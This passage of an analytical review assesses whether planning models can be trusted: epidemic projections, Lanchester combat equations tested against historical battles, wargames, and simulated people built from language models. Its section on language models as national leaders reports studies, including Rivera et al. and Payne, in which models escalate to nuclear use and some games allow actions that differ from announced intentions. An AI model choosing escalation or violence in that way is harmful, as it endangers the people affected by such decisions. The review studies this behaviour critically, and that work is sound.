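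| June | People more cautious and vaccines more protective than assumed by default | Below the default projection; inside until September under optimistic vaccine assumptions |
| July | Sudden swings in social mixing | Mostly inside the combined range of all scenarios |
| October | Omicron arrived; vaccine protection faded differently | Rose in October when the model projected a fall, then rose again with Omicron |

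Keeling and colleagues conclude that the projections were reliable enough to be useful, with admissions up to September generally inside the intervals. But the first few projections were partly lucky. Delta was about 67 percent more transmissible than the variant in the model, which on its own would have made the projections much too low, but people's caution had the opposite effect. The Hub's method would have discarded the weeks after Delta took over, whereas Keeling and colleagues count them. The data were also more likely to fall inside the intervals because those in February were very wide and the range in July combined the intervals of many scenarios. The weighted interval score would have penalised that width.

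The largest uncertainties were how well vaccines worked against new variants and how people would behave. Small errors in assumed vaccine protection can greatly change projected deaths. If a vaccine prevents 99 percent of deaths instead of 98 percent, half as many vaccinated people die.

The early projections assumed that people would mix more as soon as the law allowed it, but people became less cautious only gradually. Then mixing jumped during the European football championship in June and July, and fell when huge numbers of people received isolation alerts from the contact-tracing app. Keeling and colleagues think somebody might have foreseen that these events would matter, but not how much. They measured caution by fitting their model to the epidemic, so their evidence about behaviour depends partly on the model being right. Google's data on people's movements matched the estimates closely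 in London but less well in the North West.

The government was deciding which restrictions to lift, and the effect of each step depended largely on how people responded to it. As in CovidSim, the modellers had to assume that response.

### Predictions a year ahead

*Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* (Bowie and Friston, 2025) tests predictions for the UK over longer periods. Its compartmental model has 60 parameters and includes people's responses to the epidemic. One test compared a projection made in November 2023 with the data for the year to September 2024. The projected winter peak in infections was about 8 percent too low and ten days late. Projected hospital admissions were about 20 percent too high, and projected confirmed cases were more than double the number recorded, probably because people had stopped testing or reporting their results.

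They also refitted the model to the data available at four earlier dates and ran it forward. The table shows the size of the error after 12 months.

| Data up to the end of | Cases | Deaths | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| September 2021 | 50% | 15% | 31% |
| September 2022 | 64% | 12% | 57% |
| September 2023 | 14% | 17% | 29% |

Bowie and Friston call the early and late predictions remarkably accurate, and attribute the poor results in between mainly to new variants and changes in behaviour. The early success is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the model structure of November 2023. They had selected that structure over several years as data came in, so it already suited 2021 when they used it to predict that year. They acknowledge this. Some of their earlier real-time projections of deaths had been too low by a factor of two.

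The errors are also percentages of total deaths since February 2020, which can hide a large error in the projection for a single year. If 200,000 people have already died and 20,000 more die in the next year, a projection of 40,000 deaths for that year is twice the true number, but the projected total is only 9 percent too high.

### The difference between scenarios

Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning old models with assumptions that match what happened, which is a cleaner test than picking the closest scenario. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) does something similar with an epidemic model in which a language model supplies people's behaviour. Given the policies the government actually adopted, but no later hospital data, the model reproduced the main turning points of the autumn 2020 wave, including the downturn around the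 second national lockdown. At the longest range, it tended to exaggerate how far admissions would fall. The paper then simulates other policies, but warns that the successful test does not show that those results are correct.

None of the tests above measures the effect of a policy, because they all score outcomes under one scenario. Suppose a model's 95 percent interval is 8,000 to 16,000 deaths with a booster campaign and 10,000 to 18,000 without one. The government runs the campaign and 12,000 people die. That toll is inside both intervals, so it fits the claim that boosters saved 2,000 lives about as well as the claim that they saved nobody.

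The Hub's projections directly informed the American decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022, but Howerton and colleagues did not assess how accurately the projections captured the boosters' effect. England's decision to postpone the last step of its reopening from 21 June to 19 July 2021 raises the same problem. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* estimated that the delay would substantially shrink the third wave, but nobody can check this estimate directly because the June reopening never happened.

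*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a model's calibration in the hypothetical world of each scenario, though some scenarios worth running cannot be evaluated at all. Good scores under the scenario that occurred still give a planner some reason to trust a model, since a model that fails there probably misrepresents something that also matters under other policies.

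## Have combat models been tested against real battles?

A combat model calculates what each side in a battle or war would lose, how far it would advance and who would win. Armed forces use such models to decide which weapons to buy and how many troops to send. Epidemic modellers could compare their projections with new data every week, but large wars are rare, so combat modellers rely mostly on old battles for tests. Researchers have tested the best-known equations of combat on several of them, and no version has fitted consistently well. The large models that the Pentagon uses for planning have been tested even less, at least in public.

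### Lanchester's equations

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to calculate the advantage of concentrating forces. Suppose that x soldiers fight y enemies, and that everyone can aim at any opponent. If each enemy puts a soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier puts b enemies out of action, then

dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −bx.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives bx dx = ay dy. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the sides have x₀ and y₀ soldiers, gives Lanchester's square law:

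b(x₀² − x²) = a(y₀² − y²).

If 1,000 soldiers fight 600 equally effective enemies to the finish, then a = b and y ends at zero, so √(1,000² − 600²) = 800 soldiers survive. The larger side loses 200. If it fights the enemy in two groups of 300, one after the other, it loses about 95.

Lanchester also described a linear law, for one-on-one duels or for fire into a general area. Each side's losses are then proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers, which gives b(x₀ − x) = a(y₀ − y). In the same battle, the larger side would lose 600 soldiers whether or not the enemy divided its force. Later researchers added a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might if most losses came from disease or desertion.

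The choice of law can determine whether an army should buy more tanks or better ones. Doubling the number of tanks is worth as much as making each one four times as effective under the square law, but only twice as effective under the linear law.

### Three laws for one battle

The best-known test of the square law uses the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. J. H. Engel published it in 1954 and judged the fit by eye. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the test with modern computing power and tried the other laws too. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at first and another 19,000 within a week, and recorded their casualties every day. For the Japanese, Stymfal had only the troop numbers at the start (21,500) and at the end (almost none).

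In the table, R² is the share of the variation in American troop numbers that each law accounts for. The other columns show the American casualties that each law gives with its fitted coefficients, first for the actual landing and then for one twice as large. The actual number was about 21,000.

| Law | R² | Casualties, actual landing | Casualties, landing twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.994 | 21,000 | 10,000 |
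| Linear | 0.903 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Logarithmic | 0.941 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

All three laws come within 10 percent of the actual casualties, but their predictions for a larger landing differ widely. Under the square law, a larger landing would have halved American casualties by ending the battle sooner, while under the logarithmic law it would have doubled them.

The square law fits best of the three, but this is weak evidence that it is right. Stymfal found a wide range of other formulas with an R² above 0.99, partly because the Japanese numbers could follow almost any path between the first day and the last. R² is also a generous measure here, because American troop numbers jumped whenever reinforcements landed and the models took those reinforcements as given. The law assumes a constant American loss rate, but the rate varied widely when Stymfal estimated it separately for each day.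 Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle, because the defenders fought to the death and the two sides never switched between attack and defence.

### Battles with data for both sides

Historians have compiled daily records of both sides for two larger battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943. Jerome Bracken studied ten days of the Ardennes campaign and found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign, included air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Losses seemed to depend more on a side's own size than on the enemy's.

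*Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength. The models fitted much better when Dinges counted only the units that were fighting. Even then, R² was 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. These figures are lower than those for Iwo Jima partly because they measure the fit to each day's losses, which is a harder test than matching the number of troops remaining.

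Dinges concluded that the linear law described Kursk best. But that law fitted best when a tank counted for no more than one soldier, which suggests that the law did not reflect how the battle worked. An earlier study of Kursk by Turker Turkes found that none of the three laws fitted, and that small changes in how researchers handled the data could change which law fitted best.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that no basic Lanchester law fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others. They concluded that it "does not matter which of these laws you use", because with the right coefficients they all give about the same result. That is true when reproducing a battle whose losses are already known, but the choice of law can matter a great deal when a planner is considering a different force, as the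 figures for Iwo Jima show.

The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that compiled both databases, lists nine tests of Lanchester's equations and concludes that the equations do not work for ground combat. Dean Hartley and Robert Helmbold tested Lanchester's square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War and found it neither proven nor disproved. Their data fitted the law better when they treated the campaign as three separate battles with different loss rates. But a planner would not know in advance when one battle would end or what the loss rate in the next would be.

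The equations remained in use anyway. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), the Joint Theater Level Simulation, an American military model, used them to calculate ground losses. Other models multiply the probability that a weapon hits its target by the probability that a hit destroys it. These probabilities come from weapons tests, which are more reliable than guesses but don't include an enemy returning fire.

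### Dupuy's case for testing against history

Trevor Dupuy, a military historian who built his own combat model, thought peacetime tests were useless for validation because soldiers perform differently under real fire. *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (Dupuy, 1990) cites a study by the British analyst David Rowland. In field exercises with simulated fire, defenders with rifles almost always stopped an attack, whereas in real battles attacks usually succeeded. Rowland compared the exercises with more than 100 small battles and found that being under real fire reduced soldiers' performance by a further factor of seven to ten. Dupuy argued that historical records are often wrong, but generally by less than a factor of two.

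Dupuy therefore proposed that a valid model should predict the winner in about four battles out of five. Over five battles, its average casualty rate and rate of advance should each be within a factor of about 1.5 of the historical average. These standards are useful because a model can clearly fail them, but they are fairly lenient. If attacks usually succeed, a model that always predicts success might come close to four out of five. Averaging also lets a casualty estimate that is far too high cancel one that is far too low.

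Dupuy's main example of a failure is ATLAS, a model that analysts at NATO's military headquarters tested in the early 1960s on the German invasion of France in 1940. In the first run, the Allies reached the Rhine. The analysts adjusted the model and ran it again, and the Allies reached Berlin. By Dupuy's account, the analysts were satisfied with the model and decided that a battle from 1940 was too old to be relevant. He thought they should have rejected the model, because it could not represent the German strategy or how well each side fought.

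But analysts can often estimate fighting quality only from the results of battles, and they can't then use those same battles to test the model. Critics accused Dupuy of fitting his model to the data. A fair test would be to set each army's quality from earlier battles and then use the model to predict the result of a later one.

### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

The war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait gave modellers a rare chance to forecast a large conflict before it happened. The Dupuy Institute has collected the main forecasts of American casualties. The last row gives the Pentagon's count of actual battle casualties.

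| Forecast | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate reported in the press, September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 | – |
| Army Personnel Command, early plans | about 40,000 | – |
| Barry Posen, November | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 at the low end |
| Joshua Epstein, December | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Central Command medical staff, December | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | – | under 1,000 |
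| Army Personnel Command, February | 20,000 in the first five days | – |
| Outcome | about 600 | 148 |

The Pentagon's casualty forecasts were more than 30 times too high, though *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* exaggerates in describing them as wrong by several orders of magnitude. Part of the error came from the scenario. The early forecasts probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Fear of heavy casualties helped persuade the government to send more troops and go around the Iraqi defences, so nobody knows how many Americans would have died under the original plan.

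The forecasts of December and February are harder to excuse, because the plan had changed by then. Medical and personnel staff may have preferred to overestimate. But Epstein, who also used a combat model, and Posen, who started from casualty rates in Normandy and the Arab–Israeli wars, overestimated casualties too.

Mearsheimer came closest by judging how much better the American-led forces were than the Iraqis, without using a quantitative model. But his forecast was only an upper limit, and would have been correct even if six times as many Americans had died. One war can't show that judgement generally beats models, but it does show that models can be badly wrong about a war between unequal armies even when they correctly predict the winner.

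### The base of sand

While the Pentagon was preparing for that war, two modellers were finishing a broader critique, *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991). It drew on a workshop of scientists who had built and used military models. Davis and Blumenthal argued that the Pentagon was spending heavily on connecting models and running them across networks, but gave far too little attention to whether their contents were true. Many models were based on little knowledge of combat, and few had been seriously evaluated. Historians, operational planners and modellers rarely worked together, and no office was responsible for fixing these problems.

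A RAND survey had made the same complaint in 1972, finding basic research so neglected that it favored cutting spending on models to fund that research. Davis and Blumenthal went further and proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor historical research, share data and publish comparisons between models, including their disagreements. They did not want the office to certify models centrally.

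Official checks remained weak. *Issues and Challenges in Validating Military Simulation Models* (Elmer, 1995) cites an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that found no structured validation for 95 percent of the models it inspected. A draft Air Force policy from that year required documented validation for important models but only suggested how to do it. Ten years later, GAO, the American government's auditor, could not judge the validation of the models behind a major study of military transport because officials had documented so little of it.

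A common check is face validity, which is whether a model looks reasonable to experts. Elmer describes a standard method that treats this as the first of three steps, before testing the assumptions against data and comparing the output with the real system. Davis points out that expert judgement is the best check available for some models. It can catch obvious mistakes, but it mainly shows that the model agrees with what experts already believe. It is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar plans, where a planner most needs help.

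The Dupuy Institute has also heard officials defend models on the grounds that people have used them for decades. Long use would be good evidence if users regularly learned how their predictions turned out, but they usually don't, because most planned wars never happen.

In June 2019, the Senate Armed Services Committee told the defence secretary to set up an independent team to review the models used for planning forces and wars, and to report by the end of 2020. In its request, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Senate on Model Validation* (2019), the committee said that the Pentagon rigorously tests its engineering models of body armour and missiles. It worried that the planning models were simplistic by comparison and had not had "the same level of scrutiny". A month later, in *Status of Defense Act*, Lawrence (2019) asked readers whether anyone knew more about the effort.

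The team's findings, if it produced any, do not seem to be public. There also seems to be no public official assessment from 2025 or 2026 of how well the Pentagon's planning models reproduce real wars. But the Army's analysis centre has used the Ardennes data in a validation effort, and a reader who seems to work on the Army's campaign models commented on the Dupuy Institute's website that the Army had been comparing them with the 2003 invasion of Iraq since 2007. Such tests are better than relying on experts alone, but the quick victory over Iraq's much weaker army is a poor test of a model for a war with China or Russia. There may also be classified tests, which outsiders can't judge.

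### What a bad model is good for

A model that can't predict a war may still have other uses. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), the RAND statistician James Hodges suggested legitimate uses for a model that nobody had shown to be accurate. The table lists these uses and how well each would suit an automated planner.

| Use | Could an automated planner use the model this way? |
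|---|---|
| Organising data | Yes, for example to track fuel and ammunition |
| Suggesting ideas | Yes, if something other than the model tests them |
| Arguing from unfavourable assumptions | Yes, if it knows which way the model errs |
| Running an automatic system judged by its real results | Yes for restocking supplies, where errors show quickly and cost little, but not for choosing a war plan |
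| Training people | Only if the model teaches the right lessons |
| Helping people communicate | Only as an aid to people who make the decision |
| Illustrating an idea in order to sell it | No, because the illustration adds no evidence |

Davis and Blumenthal made a similar defence, arguing that people should treat combat models less as "answer machines" than as ways to organise knowledge and explore possibilities. An automated planner could explore far more possibilities than a human team, but it could not justify carrying out the highest-scoring plan just because of its score, because that would treat the score as a prediction.

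People most often defend models that have not passed validation by saying they are useful for training. Officers can practise giving orders and keeping supplies moving even if the simulated casualties are wrong, but they may also learn false rules. A reader's reply to Dupuy's talk quotes an Army handbook from the late 1990s that warned against using training simulations to validate war plans.

In one RAND model, which the Army War College has used, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage in numbers loses the same fraction of its troops as the defender. When the Dupuy Institute checked this against 243 battles from before 1900 and 628 from the 20th century, only one battle in each group came close to fitting it. Officers trained on that model might wait for reinforcements they did not need. An AI system trained in such a simulation could learn to do the same, and would have no experience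 of real combat to correct it.

Arguing from unfavourable assumptions is the most promising use of these models for a planner, because it can support a decision even when the right model is unknown. With the coefficients fitted to Iwo Jima, the Americans would have needed about 49,000 troops to win under the square law, if all had landed at once, and about 22,000 under the linear law. A planner that knew those coefficients could conclude that 73,000 troops were enough without knowing which law was right. It could not decide the same way whether to send twice as many, because doing so would prevent about 10,000 casualties under the square law and none under the linear law.

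## Do wargames show what people would really do, and can language models play them?

In a wargame, people playing the opposing sides decide what to do, and umpires or rules determine what happens next. A wargame can therefore produce a surprise attack or a foolish decision that a combat model's formulas leave out. But players are expensive, so most games run only once. A plan that would fail in three games out of ten has a 70% chance of looking sound in a single game.

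Language models could play the same game thousands of times. The extra runs would help a planner only if the models decide the way human players would and human players decide the way real leaders would.

### What one game can show

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that a game yields "indicative" knowledge. It can point to possibilities and likely causes and effects, such as a flaw in a plan, but it can't predict a war, because too much about war is unknown. Some findings are firmer, such as when a state emergency agency learned in a homeland-security game that it had to request federal help formally instead of waiting for it to arrive, which is also true outside the game.

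What a game can show also depends on how the umpires work. In a rigid game, fixed rules and tables decide every result, so analysts can trace an outcome back to the players' decisions. In a free game, umpires use their judgement, and they sometimes choose an outcome because the sponsors need the game to reach a certain point. Rubel thinks free games can expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win. Counting results across games doesn't solve this problem. If ships of one type sink in two games, they may look vulnerable, but the umpires of the second game may have sunk them on purpose to see how commanders handled reports of the losses.

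Chance can also make a wargame's result misleading. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small fleet badly beat a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, each with a one-in-five chance, for a combined probability of about 3 in 10,000. A computer model could repeat the battle a thousand times and show how unusual that result was, but analysts who play the game only once have no other results to compare it with.

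Players are also more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. In Cold War games, they often left ships full of troops in exposed positions and lost them. Players also know when the game will end, so they have no reason to keep anything in reserve for afterward. Sponsors can increase this aggression. The official conclusion from a large naval game in 2000 was that fast decisions had brought victory. But the game's directors had pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide quickly and aggressively, so Rubel, who watched the game, considers the conclusion invalid.

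### Famous games and forgotten ones

Between the world wars, the Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war with Japan. The games consistently indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the way, in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall Islands. Officers who wanted to sail straight from Hawaii still prevailed until the mid-1930s. In 1944, the Navy took the Marshalls and the Marianas before it returned to the Philippines. This was a success for the games, but the finding was mainly about distance and supply, which depend less on how people behave than most questions about war do.

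Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that, because of these games, nothing in the Pacific war had surprised the Navy except the kamikaze attacks. But he also said many people had played the war in many ways. Some of those games were bound to resemble the real war, and a planner in 1935 could not have known which.

In 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff gamed its plan to attack Midway. American bombers from the island sank a Japanese carrier in the game, and the umpires returned it to play. Historians often cite this as proof of arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires because the dice had given high-level bombers a hit, and such bombers rarely hit ships. In the real battle, they hit none of the carriers. The planners failed more seriously when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones during the raid. They seem to have ignored the question, and they did not add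 more search flights. American carriers did ambush the fleet, and all four Japanese carriers in the raiding force sank. The game had raised the right possibility without showing how likely it was. The story also rests on a memoir that a Japanese naval officer published in 1955, so hindsight may have shaped it.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American exercise that cost about $250 million and combined live troops with simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation. The controllers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do. He stepped down as commander, and the American side then won. Restarting was reasonable because thousands of troops still had training to do, but it was a mistake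 to treat the later victory as evidence for the American side's new methods of war. The organisers later acknowledged in their own report that they had scripted the ending. The invasion of Iraq the next year could not test the first result, because Iraq had almost no navy. Van Riper's attack exposed a weakness in the plan, but one run could not show how often such an attack would work.

People remember these games because each contains a warning that somebody was slow to accept, and they easily forget games whose warnings came to nothing. To find out how often games are right, researchers would have to score the forgotten ones too, and some influential games can't be scored at all. Proud Prophet, an American game played in 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea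 that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The new policy may well have been wiser, but researchers can't check the game's outcome against a real nuclear exchange because there hasn't been one.

### Language models in charge of countries

In 2023, the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model run all eight fictional nations in each simulation, which lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, the model wrote down its private reasoning for each nation and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions per nation. A separate model, always GPT-3.5, described the consequences. The researchers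 ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

They scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. The table shows the share of actions in the three most severe categories from the neutral start, and the average score per nation per turn from all three starts. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

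| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent | Nuclear | Score, neutral | Score, invasion | Score, cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

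No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks from any starting point, and all the models built up their armed forces. From the neutral start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, without an obvious pattern.

The ranking depends partly on the scoring. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base from the neutral start, although GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. Even in the neutral start, the prompts told some nations that they wanted to change the world order. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive. They add that people tend to be more cautious in similar games, but no people played this one, so the experiment didn't measure the difference.

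### The same crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same game. They recruited 214 national-security experts and divided them into 48 teams, which advised the American president during a fictional standoff with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. On the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and how aggressively China reacted.

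In the simulated games, a single model wrote a six-member team's discussion and then gave the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games in each version of the set-up. The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the experts', and how often teams were aggressive on the second move.

| Players | Actions matching the experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
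|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily act more like people. The matches are also weaker evidence than they look, because with only 48 human teams, a fairly large difference between models and experts could go undetected.

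A planner needs to know how people's choices would change with circumstances, so the random changes to the scenario are a more useful test. Only China's reaction had a significant effect on the experts' choices. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whereas GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. It is encouraging that the same factor mattered for the experts and the two GPT-4 models, but the size of its effect could still differ.

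The wording of the instructions changed the results too. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Having the models write out a discussion before deciding also made their choices more aggressive.

### Nuclear crises and the rules of the game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, each model facing both rivals and a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at once.

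At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated an attack or threat by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

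GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never beat another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A planner who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it acts when there is one.

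The rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that held back against an aggressive opponent would therefore lose, even if restraint might work in a real crisis. Payne treats GPT-5.2's early losses as evidence that restraint invites exploitation, but those losses followed largely from the rules. The prompts also cast one side as the aggressor and, in some games, said that its opportunity might not come again. In one game, Claude gave both as reasons for threatening a strategic strike. The rules and prompts may explain why all three models escalated so much, though not why they behaved so differently under the same conditions.

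A small experiment supports the suspicion that an explicit goal to win drives much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran each version only a few times.

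Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Both explanations could be right, since a goal might lead a model to act on what it has learned. To separate the causes, League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, with and without set goals and with and without a menu of moves.

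Other games have been less violent. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, the models' use of nuclear weapons usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. The author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises, but the agreement is only modest support because the same person interpreted both.

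### What defence organisations are doing with AI players

There is little public evidence that armed forces use AI players to choose real plans. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and their games are among the clearest current examples of AI players at a defence institution. They want laboratories, universities and AI companies to study AI players together, using classified information and models that don't change during a study. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench*, published on 3 December 2026, presented a related benchmark that tests how models answer questions about nuclear policy rather than how they play wargames. Scale AI built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

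Panda and Reddie would use language models to write scenarios, answer players' questions and analyse transcripts, while people make the decisions. They regard games played entirely by models as evidence only about the models. League and Dawson agree that such games provide little evidence of how people would fight, but think them worth playing because leaders will increasingly take advice from AI. That justifies studying the models, but not substituting them for people.

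Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* and argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. One concern is that a model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model umpiring a game tends to describe events as hostile, even cautious players may end up at war.

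### Do models escalate more than people?

Of these experiments, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues can answer this directly, and the answer depends on the model. They measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions a team took minus the number of de-escalatory ones. When the models wrote out long discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. After a de-escalatory first move, all three turned aggressive more often than the experts did, but the experts' rate was 65 percent, give or take about 14 points, a range that includes GPT-4's rate. Payne's summary, that the study found models significantly more aggressive than people, is too strong.

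Older programs give the claim some support, though they had little in common with language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Emery, which found that when the American military replaced human players with computer models, the games became more "rational" but involved more nuclear use.

Payne compares the models with history, in which no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But no real leader has had to make decisions under that game's rules, and Payne concedes that the world may have been lucky. So some models probably escalate more than people in some games, but nobody has shown that language models in general do.

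### Do models resemble people on average?

Wargames show to some extent what people would really do, but a planner also needs to know what unusual people would do. Suppose one leader in twenty would answer a blockade with a missile attack. A model that always played the typical leader would be right 95 percent of the time, but the planner would never see the attack.

The models of 2024 were poor at reproducing such differences. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated team members also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss the options until they reached agreement. The researchers expected better models to improve the discussions, but nobody seems to have used the models of 2026 to repeat the comparison with human experts.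 In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how weird people are.

Running the same model more times doesn't add this variety. League and Dawson point out that repetition measures a model's bias more precisely without removing it. Using several models helps a little, since Payne's three played very differently, but there is no reason to expect different companies' models to differ from one another in the ways leaders do.

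### Do players resemble real leaders?

A model that imitated human players perfectly would also copy their faults. Rubel believes players are more aggressive than leaders because nobody really dies in a game. If so, a model that matched the players exactly would also be too aggressive, and a less aggressive model might be closer to a real president. The experts in the Taiwan game had relevant experience, but they were not the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, and the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

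Nobody can measure the gap between players and leaders in nuclear war, because nuclear powers have never used the weapons against each other. Smaller crises offer more evidence, but a model may reproduce the outcome of a famous one from its training data. When League and Dawson ran games set in the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A fairer test would use crises that began after the model's training data end, and record what the model and a group of human players each predict the leaders will do.

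## Do simulated people made from language models behave like real ones?

Most policies depend on how millions of people react, so a planner has to simulate the public as well as its leaders. Language models can do this at low cost. The simulated people give plausible answers, and their average answers to familiar questions can come close to those of a real survey. But the models are poor at predicting how one person's answers differ from another's, and the simulated answers usually vary less than real people's do. Nobody has yet shown that a society of simulated people responds to a policy as a real one would.

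### How to build a simulated person

A language model takes a text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. To simulate a person, a researcher writes a text, called a prompt, that describes somebody and asks what that person would say or do. The description, called a persona, can be a long record of a real person's answers or a few invented facts, such as an age, a job and a town. A simulation of a particular real person is called a digital twin.

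In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions, which came to about 128,000 characters. They then added a new survey to the prompt and had the model fill it in. If an answer was missing or out of range, the program prompted the model again.

An agent that goes through a series of events also needs a memory. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a program stores what happens to the agent and retrieves whatever seems relevant to its next decision. Many agents also make plans. The model returns an action, such as posting a message, and the program updates the simulated world.

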